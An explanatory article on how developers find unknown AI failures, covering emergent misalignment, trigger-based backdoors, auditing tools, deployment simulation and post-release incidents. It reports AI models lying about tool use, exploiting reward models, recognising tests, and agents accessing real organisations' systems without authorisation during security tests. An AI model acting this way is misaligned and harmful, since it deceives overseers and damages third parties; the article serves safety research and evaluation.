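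The insecure code alone was not enough to produce the effect. When the researchers changed each example so that the user asked for insecure code, say for teaching purposes, the model did not become broadly misaligned. A model they trained on secure code did not either. They suggest that the apparent intent behind the replies matters. Someone who hides a flaw in another person's program is probably malicious, but someone who supplies a flawed program on request may just be helping a teacher.

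The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked for showing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Other groups have reported it in much smaller models after training on different material, such as bad medical advice.

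Researchers disagree about how easily developers can keep a model from learning to give harmful answers while they train it to write code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that harmful answers usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, a developer could have stopped in time and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. Betley and colleagues, who followed the training of a smaller model, doubted that stopping early would work. Even if it does, developers will have to test the model on questions unrelated to code to know when to stop.

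Few people seem to have expected the result. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it. Owain Evans, who supervised the original research, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that implied it, and that the people his team had asked to guess the outcome in "a little survey" had not expected it either. The two surveys may be the same one, so this evidence is limited, but it is consistent with the surprise that researchers expressed afterwards.

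Soligo and colleagues offer part of an explanation. A model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow task, but they found that misbehaving generally is a more stable and efficient solution. This resembles underspecification, since examples of insecure code fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "be malicious". People assume that the model will learn the narrower rule because that is how they would describe the task.

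Even a developer who looks for broad misalignment can miss it. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave more harmful answers when they had to respond in Python code, like the training examples. Some models seemed unaffected until the researchers asked for this format. The researchers also produced models that misbehaved only when a message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. Tests made up of ordinary conversations would have missed this fault.

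Reading the training data may not help developers much either. Qureshi, who interviewed Evans for 80,000 Hours, describes an experiment in which Evans's team added 90 biographical facts to a model's training data, such as a person's favourite soup or composer. No single fact would have worried a reviewer, but they all matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify as him.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text has no visible connection to the trait. This matters because developers often train one model on another's output, a method known as distillation. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Cloud and colleagues' work as evidence that misalignment can spread this way. OpenAI could remove goblins from its data because it knew which words to look for, but developers cannot filter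 out a trait that leaves no recognisable sign in the text.

### Averages are easier to predict than individual failures

Developers can still predict much of a model's average performance. Larger models trained on more data generally do better on both ordinary and harder tests. In the image experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, the larger model scored 86.2% on ordinary photographs and 55.5% on pixelated ones, while the smaller model scored 75.9% and 19.7%. A developer who had trained a few copies of the smaller model could also have predicted the next copy's score on ordinary photographs to within a fraction of a percentage point.

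But that developer could not have predicted which photographs the next copy would get wrong. Although the 50 copies were almost equally accurate, any two of them disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs on average. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions, they disagreed about half the time.

Even emergent misalignment is fairly predictable on average. A model represents each question as a long list of numbers, so researchers can measure the distance between two questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 questions were from the harmful training examples before fine-tuning. The closer a question was to the examples, the more malicious the answers tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Simply instructing a model to be evil did not produce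 this pattern consistently. Li and colleagues therefore reject the popular idea that fine-tuning gives the model a general evil persona. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal numbers before fine-tuning could help predict its later behaviour.

The correlation is less useful for predicting individual answers than it may seem. Li and colleagues calculated it from the average scores of groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out differences between individual questions. They also reported it for whichever layer of the model gave the best result. Adding a few random fragments of text to the end of a question hardly changed its meaning but changed how malicious the answers were. On average, scores for the same question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Each score was an average of 30 answers,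 so the variation was not just due to the luck of a single answer.

Distance did not reliably predict these changes. A more detailed measure predicted them moderately well, but the researchers had fitted it to answers the model gave after its harmful training, so a developer could not have used it as a warning before training began.

Developers can therefore forecast the average correctly and still miss a blind spot, because the forecast would be the same whether the failures were scattered or all of one kind, as in the example of the nurse's asthma calls.

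## How are unknown failures found before release?

Developers look for unknown failures by searching existing data for errors, trying to make a system fail, and replaying real conversations through a new model. Each method requires something that testers may not have, such as correct answers to compare with or access to users' past conversations, and that requirement largely determines which failures the method can find.

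### Looking for confident errors on a budget

Testers looking for a model's unknown unknowns usually have to pay for each correct answer, for example by asking a doctor to read a scan. Lakkaraju and colleagues treated this as a search problem. The tester has a set of cases that the model has labelled with high confidence, but cannot see the model's training data and can check only some of the cases. Each error the tester finds earns one point, minus a small charge for the cost of checking. Checking the cases where the model is least sure mostly turns up errors that testers could already suspect from its low confidence.

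In the researchers' example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs of black dogs and of white or brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the model may ignore noses and whiskers and confidently call a white dog a cat.

The method first groups cases with similar features and similar model confidence, and gives each group a short description. For example, white dogs should end up together. If the model gets one of them wrong, it will probably get others wrong for the same reason.

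The next step is to decide which group to check. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to choose between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") without knowing how often each one pays out. The algorithm checks one case from every group, and after that always picks the group *i* with the highest value of

*ū*(*i*) + *b*(*i*).

Here *ū*(*i*) is the average reward from the group so far, and *b*(*i*) is an uncertainty bonus, which is larger for groups the tester has checked less. The bonus keeps one unlucky check from ruling out a group. A group, unlike a slot machine, runs out of errors as the tester finds them, so the algorithm gives less weight to a group's old results as fewer of its cases remain.

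Checking a few items from each group, then focusing on the groups with errors, can save a lot of checking. Suppose 1,000 photographs fall into ten equal groups, and one group contains all 50 errors. A tester who checks 100 photographs at random will find five errors on average. A tester who checks five from each group, then spends the other 50 checks on the group where errors turned up, will find about 27.

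In the experiment with cats and dogs, the algorithm repeatedly checked white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training photographs, but few white cats. It did better than several simpler strategies, including two that could use the training data.

The method works only if errors cluster and the recorded features distinguish failing cases from the rest. Otherwise, no algorithm can do better than a blind search. For example, a tester who had not recorded which messages to ChatGPT Health included laboratory results could not have used the method to explain the missing crisis banner. In three of their four datasets, Lakkaraju and colleagues created the blind spots themselves by removing certain kinds of cases from the training data, so their results show how well the method works when errors cluster, but not how often real errors do.

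### Many errors can come from one blind spot

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that this scoring rewards a tester for finding the same fault repeatedly. Every confident error earns one point, so a tester who finds a group of inputs with many such errors does best by staying in that group. When they applied this strategy to a classifier of cats and dogs, most of the first five errors were images of similar tabby cats near a cage. Finding another such image would teach a tester less than finding an error of a different kind.

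They proposed scoring a set of errors by how much of the data it helps to explain:

*U* = Σ *c*(*x*) · max sim(*x*, *q*).

The sum runs over all test cases *x*. The model's confidence in a case is *c*(*x*), and max sim(*x*, *q*) is the similarity between that case and the nearest error *q* the tester has found. An error close to an earlier one adds little to the score. A search designed for this score beat the bandit algorithm by 24 to 46% on four datasets. The comparison was not quite fair, because Lakkaraju and colleagues designed the bandit algorithm to maximise a different score.

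Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, raised a more basic objection. Earlier searches typically counted an error as confident if the model's confidence was above 65%. But a model that is 65% confident should be wrong 35% of the time, so finding some of those errors shows only that its confidence is accurate. Maurer and Bennette wanted to find places where the model is wrong more often than its confidence implies. They therefore made the reward for an error depend on the model's confidence *c*:

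log(1/(1 − *c*)).

An error at 99% confidence then scores more than four times as much as one at 65%. In one comparison, checking the least certain cases also achieved a higher coverage score than Bansal and Weld's search, although Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite. One problem is that the coverage score can reward an error the model was unsure about if that error lies near cases where the model was confident.

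All these experiments used small classifiers that chose between two labels. The algorithms don't apply directly to chatbots, because a chatbot's answer may be partly right and may come without a confidence score. Bansal and Weld's objection also applies to chatbots, since a tester who reports fifty failures may have found fifty blind spots or only one.

### Describing what the errors have in common

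Slice discovery looks for what a model's errors have in common, using cases for which the tester knows the correct answers. A slice is a group of examples that share a characteristic. For instance, some models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays have learned to look for chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. These models often make mistakes on patients without a drain, who may not have been treated yet. If the data don't record who has a drain, testers can't simply sort the errors by that feature.

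*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) looks for unknown failures in three steps. It first converts each image into a list of numbers, using a model that gives similar numbers to an image and a phrase that describes it. It then uses a statistical procedure to group images that have similar numbers, correct answers and predictions, which tends to separate false alarms from correct detections. Finally, it subtracts from each group what is typical of the group's main class and finds the phrase closest to what remains. If a bird detector often reports birds in empty skies, the phrase should be something like "sky".

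To measure how often this works, the researchers set up 1,235 tests in which a model did worse on a slice they already knew about. The tests used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some used a simulated model whose errors were concentrated in the chosen slice. A real model may have other faults, and a method that found one of those would have scored lower even though its discovery was correct.

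Domino identified the slice in 36% of the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but it still missed nearly two thirds of the faults that the researchers knew were there. On photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35 to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

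The recovery rate for real faults could be higher or lower. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial images to have known blind spots. Success in finding them depended on factors such as how many a model had and which features defined them, neither of which a developer knows when looking for unknown faults.

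People also have to interpret the groups that a program finds. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), an evaluation with human users, found that different people formed different hypotheses from the same group. It also found that a description could fit most of the images in a group even if the model did not do worse on all images of that kind. For example, if a program groups 20 misread photographs and 15 of them show snow, the model may still read most snowy photographs correctly. The tester needs to try the model on new snowy photographs before reporting a blind spot.

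### Training an opponent to find the flaw

A search of existing cases can find only the failures they contain. Adversarial search instead creates new cases designed to make the system fail. Its best-known success came in the board game Go.

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In work first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This opponent eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. Its most successful attack led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo apparently did not detect the danger until too late. Human experts learned the attack and used it, without a computer's help, to beat superhuman programs.

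Ordinary play had not exposed this flaw in KataGo, probably because strong players have little reason to create such positions. The flaw was also hard to remove, since the researchers could still exploit it in versions trained against the attack.

KataGo's record against strong players was good evidence about normal games, but not about games against someone looking for a weakness. Adversarial search can prove that a failure exists, but it doesn't show how often that failure would occur in ordinary use. Go suits this method unusually well because the rules determine who won. A search for a chatbot's failures needs some other way to judge each conversation.

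### Using one model to audit another

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses language models to hold test conversations and judge them. A tester describes a scenario in a few sentences. An auditor model then converses with the model under test, playing the user and making up the results of any tool calls. Another model scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception or helping with misuse. This lets a tester try many scenarios without writing out each conversation. Anthropic later released Bloom, which generates scenarios to measure how often one chosen behaviour occurs.

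A model's overall score in such an audit can be hard to interpret. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ranked models from four companies by how often a judge model found any fault in their replies to 10,000 ordinary prompts. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs, which is surprising because Petri's scenarios target serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary replies may be evidence of how a model behaves in more serious situations, or that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults such as hallucination. If common faults explain the agreement, a good overall score is weak evidence that a model has no rare and serious faults.

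Researchers can test what an audit might miss by planting a flaw in a model. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 by training a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score replies during training. The model had learned, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams investigated the model without being told the flaw, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internal numbers and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

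Outside auditors are usually in the fourth team's position. Unlike a developer testing a new model, the successful teams also had good reason to expect that there was something to find.

### Replaying real conversations

An audit built from invented scenarios depends on somebody, or some model, inventing the right ones. Deployment simulation instead uses situations that users have already created. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe how they do this at OpenAI:

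1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an earlier model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the instructions that a grading model will use to recognise each kind of misbehaviour, then measure how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
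5. After release, apply the same instructions to real replies and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and every conversation with an attached file. The simulation therefore does not cover conversations in which, for example, someone uploads laboratory results to ask about their health.

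Each replay produces only one reply, so it cannot show how a user and the new model would influence each other over a longer conversation. In preliminary experiments, adding more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

This method also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations. The traditional tests were often recognisable from their format, for instance because a question looked like part of an exam.

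### How accurate were the forecasts for GPT-5.4?

The team forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to falsely claiming to have finished a task. OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls these forecasts pre-registered, but only the first set, registered on 6 March, came before the model's release. The team then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so those rates did not influence the revised forecasts.

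These are five of the 20 results, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the releases, the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. This is impressive for such rare behaviour, and the forecast that the rate of lying about tools would triple was correct.

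For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, though they were closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Williams and colleagues point out that the forecasts were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these changes, but nobody can tell before release which categories will have them.

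Simulation looked better when the researchers compared it with one of OpenAI's usual evaluations, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the usual evaluation did so in 7, about as many as expected from guessing.

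### Calculator hacking

The method has been shown to detect only one new kind of misbehaviour, calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that model's release, they found that their automated audit would have caught it in advance. The method's least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking.

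That is encouraging, but it is a single success, achieved in hindsight with a relatively common fault. For GPT-5.4, the simulation then forecast that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the rate rose to 35.2.

The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they could measure by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. They estimate that without these differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT users. They have since fixed this, but they won't know how well the fix works until they can check later forecasts.

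OpenAI estimates that these experiments could not measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. For finding new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, the team set a higher threshold of about one in 35,000, which assumes that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in the sample. An audit can also miss behaviour that isn't recognised as a fault. Replayed conversations would probably have contained OpenAI's goblins, for instance, but an audit for deception could easily have ignored them.

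### Testing by outsiders, and the problem of tools

Outside researchers cannot normally see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. When two models were compared, predictions based on WildChat correctly identified the one that would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

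This is good enough to give outsiders a rough idea of common failures in ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat conversations even elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. But errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, including calculator hacking, than in the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so they provide little information about long tasks.

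Agents are difficult to simulate even with private data. An agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result can depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks OpenAI's employees had given to Codex.

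This simulator had the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. To test how realistic its results were, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one in 49.5% of cases, up from 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources, and close to the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 also served as the simulator, so it might have overlooked its own mistakes. More reassuringly, GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real coding tasks.

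### Choosing and combining methods

| Method | What it needs | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search on a budget | Unlabelled cases, confidence scores and someone to check answers | Clusters of confident errors | Errors that are scattered or that the recorded features can't distinguish |
| Slice discovery | Many cases with correct answers | Groups of errors that people may be able to describe | Kinds of case absent from the data, and many that are present |
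| Adversarial search | Many attempts and a clear definition of failure | Failures that ordinary use rarely exposes | How often they would occur in ordinary use |
| Automated auditing | Scenarios, an auditor model and a judge model | Misbehaviour in long, invented conversations | Faults outside the scenarios or that the judge doesn't recognise |
| Deployment simulation | Recent conversations and reliable graders | Fairly common misbehaviour and its approximate rate | Very rare failures and new kinds of use |

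A developer can combine these methods. For example, if an adversarial search revealed that a health chatbot sometimes omits its crisis banner when a message includes laboratory results, replaying past conversations would show how often the failure affects real users. But an automated search might miss the failure, because a reply without the banner may contain nothing harmful for a grader to notice.

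## How are unknown failures found after release?

After release, people use a system in far more ways than testers could try, and failures that testing missed begin to appear. The developer may learn of one from a complaint, its own records, an outside researcher or a news report. Sometimes nobody notices a failure until it has hurt someone. How long discovery takes depends largely on whether the people who run into a failure can recognise it.

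### What users complain about

After release, a system has enough users trying it under real conditions to encounter rare failures. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) looked for users' complaints in 4,438 Reddit posts about seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with 48,797 comments. A language model sorted the problems into seven categories from a US government framework for managing AI risks. It chose the same category as the researchers for 87% of a sample of 200. The most common complaints were about chatbots that gave wrong answers or didn't work properly.

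Users can only complain about failures they notice, so this ranking leaves out every wrong answer that a user believed. Someone in crisis who sees no crisis-line banner in ChatGPT Health cannot know that one should have appeared. The researchers also started from Reddit's top-ranking posts, which favour problems that annoy many people over those that seriously harm a few.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

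Users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. The company could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, and began investigating only in late August, after the reports became more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the worse answers to three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

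| Fault | Possible effect | Began | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to the wrong kind of server | Worse answers | 5 August | From 4 September |
| A wrong setting made very unlikely words likely | Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| A fault in a compiler, which translates code for the chips, sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Worse answers | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

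The first fault affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used the coding agent Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user who sent 100 would have a 55% chance of being affected at least once. In practice, once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, the next ones usually did too. Some users therefore got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports conflicted.

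Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the system, and releases to a small group first. It says that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy scores. Noise can hide such a fault. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a 1,000-question test correctly, and 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server. Getting all eight of those wrong would lower its score by only about 0.6 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3. A test that bypassed the live system's routing could not have caught this fault. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

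Its privacy rules also slowed the investigation because they limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not reported. These limits protect users but make it harder to find the examples needed to reproduce a fault.

The compiler fault was especially hard to find. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely word sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding. The deeper fault came and went with unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were running. The same prompt could succeed once and then fail, so a user who reran it would have taken the failure for bad luck.

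Anthropic announced on 12 September in its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes of the faults, 38 days after the first one began. The investigation did not start until roughly three weeks after the first fault began.

### A similar problem in 2026

Users complained about Claude Code again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

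- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion continued for the rest of the session, making Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
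- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Only the second and third changes caused unknown failures. When Anthropic made the first change, it knew that less reasoning would produce slightly worse results, but it misjudged whether users would accept this in return for speed.

The bug in the second change got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Staff also had trouble reproducing it because two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, happened to hide it. Staff were testing a slightly different product from the one customers used. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

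The third change had passed several weeks of testing. The company found the damage only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic says specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find these problems. Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. These users were unusually well placed to notice a decline, since programmers may use the tool all day and faulty code often fails visibly. People who occasionally ask a chatbot a legal or medical question would find it much harder to tell that its answers had become worse.

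### Searching the records

A developer that keeps records of what its models do can search those records for failures that nobody has reported, but only if someone thinks to look. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that this disclosure prompted the company to search 141,006 runs of its own security tests. It found six in which Claude had accessed real organisations' systems without authorisation. It had identified all six by the day after the search began, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

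The discovery lag is the time between when a failure occurs and when the developer discovers it. It was weeks or months in each of these cases from 2026.

| What happened | Event | Developer learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | By 12 August | 23 September |
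| Claude models accessed the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's security tests | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini accessed the systems of three companies during a security test | May | Late July | By 19 September |

All three cases occurred in tests, so the records were available to search. The lag could be longer in ordinary use, where privacy rules limit what engineers may read. The table also leaves out failures that no one has found yet, so it probably makes discovery look faster than it is.

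The public often learned of a failure only some time after the developer did. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from government documents. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs, but did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until 10 September. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first read the message the next day. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard four days later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". The prime minister made the case public on 23 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

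Google kept its case private for longer, and The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Google learned of the incidents at the end of July and felt they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google thought its safety checks had worked, because Gemini stopped before doing further damage.

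The testing firm Irregular was involved in both the Google and Anthropic tests, and told ETV Bharat that the same problem had affected several AI companies. The two cases are therefore more like one fault found twice than two independent failures.

The victims of such an intrusion may not notice it. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected anything. Harm is even less likely to reveal a failure when it resembles something that happens anyway. If a chatbot tells someone with a severe asthma attack to see a doctor in a day or two and that person dies, the family may blame the asthma and never mention the chatbot.

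### What incident databases count

Incident databases collect known failures so that people can learn from cases outside their own organisation. The AI Incident Database groups reports about the same event under one number. Its entry for the Medicare portal, Incident 1707, links to several reports. Another entry covers a report by the consultancy Deloitte for the Australian government, in which academics found references to works that did not exist. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that also covers hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an incident. Its entries include AI-written summaries and an explanation of why the event was classified as an incident or a hazard.

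The number of incidents in a database depends partly on how events are grouped. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers in one entry what Anthropic counts as three incidents and six test runs. A database with a separate entry for each affected organisation would have a higher total for the same events.

Incident databases don't record how often people used the systems without incident, so their totals can't show how often the systems fail. Suppose a database records 100 incidents in a year with one billion uses, and 200 in a year with four billion. The number of incidents per use has halved, even though the total has doubled. This comparison also assumes that people report the same share of failures each year, but a run of news stories could easily lead them to report a larger share.

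The same problem affects research based on these databases. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models examine 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database and counted an incident as overreliance only if all three agreed. The yearly number of overreliance incidents rose as AI spread, and they remained a substantial share of all reported incidents. Looking at the share corrects for growth in total reports, but not for changes in which incidents people report. A lawyer who cites invented cases in court will probably attract attention, while an office worker who copies a wrong figure from a chatbot probably won't. The database is good evidence that overreliance causes real incidents, but it can't show how often users over-rely on AI.

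### Getting a report to the people who can fix the flaw

Outside researchers can find failures that are hard to see from complaints or records, for example by sending a chatbot two versions of the same message. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this with and without laboratory results. But outside researchers usually can't see how often real users send such messages, and they may not know whom to tell about the failures they find.

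In 2025, Shayne Longpre and others proposed reporting AI flaws through a system like the one security researchers use for software. In that system, someone who finds a weakness reports it to the maker, and a coordinating body can pass the report to other affected companies before the details become public. They called for standard reports on AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to send each report to every developer it concerns. The proposal also covered flaws unrelated to security, so someone could report a chatbot's tendency to give dangerous medical advice.

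*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows the need for coordination by comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know which channels existed. The study found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect the competitors' models. A researcher who finds that the same wording gets dangerous advice from three companies' chatbots may therefore have to fill in three different forms, and a company that receives no form may never learn of the problem.

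Many forms also don't ask for details that developers need, such as the model version and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product. In Anthropic's 2025 case, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its worst, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service, so developers would have learned little about the cause from a complaint that mentioned only "Claude".

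Longpre and colleagues built a shared form to solve these problems. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence. Only six fields are compulsory. The software then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can send to any of dozens of developers, databases and security agencies at once. The software doesn't store reports by default, partly because a central collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers.

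The researchers developed the form with feedback from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. Participation is voluntary, however, and submitting the form does not by itself satisfy the incident-reporting laws that some governments are introducing. The researchers tested early versions by having security researchers report real flaws they had already found, which helped to fix confusing questions. They have not yet measured whether the form leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them sooner. Legal protection for researchers is not yet standard, so someone who finds a flaw may still have to weigh the value of reporting it against the risk of being sued.

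## How much does a clean test record prove?

If a system passes all of *n* tests, its true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. After 100 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. This holds only if the tests resemble real use and are independent of each other, the system stays the same, and the grader makes no mistakes. Tests of AI systems often break at least one of these conditions.

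### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of cases. It passes one random test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which

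(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

When a system passes every check, dividing three by the number of checks gives an approximate 95% upper bound on its failure rate. This shortcut is called the rule of three. After 3,000 clean checks, the bound is 0.1%, so the system could fail about 1,000 times in a million uses without contradicting the test record. It might also never fail, since the bound is only the highest failure rate that is plausible given the record.

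The same formula shows how easily tests can miss a particular flaw. Suppose a chatbot always gives dangerous advice on one kind of case that makes up one in a thousand cases. The chance that 500 random tests include no such case is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.

| Random tests | Chance of missing a flaw that affects 1 case in 1,000 | Upper bound after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.6% |
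| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
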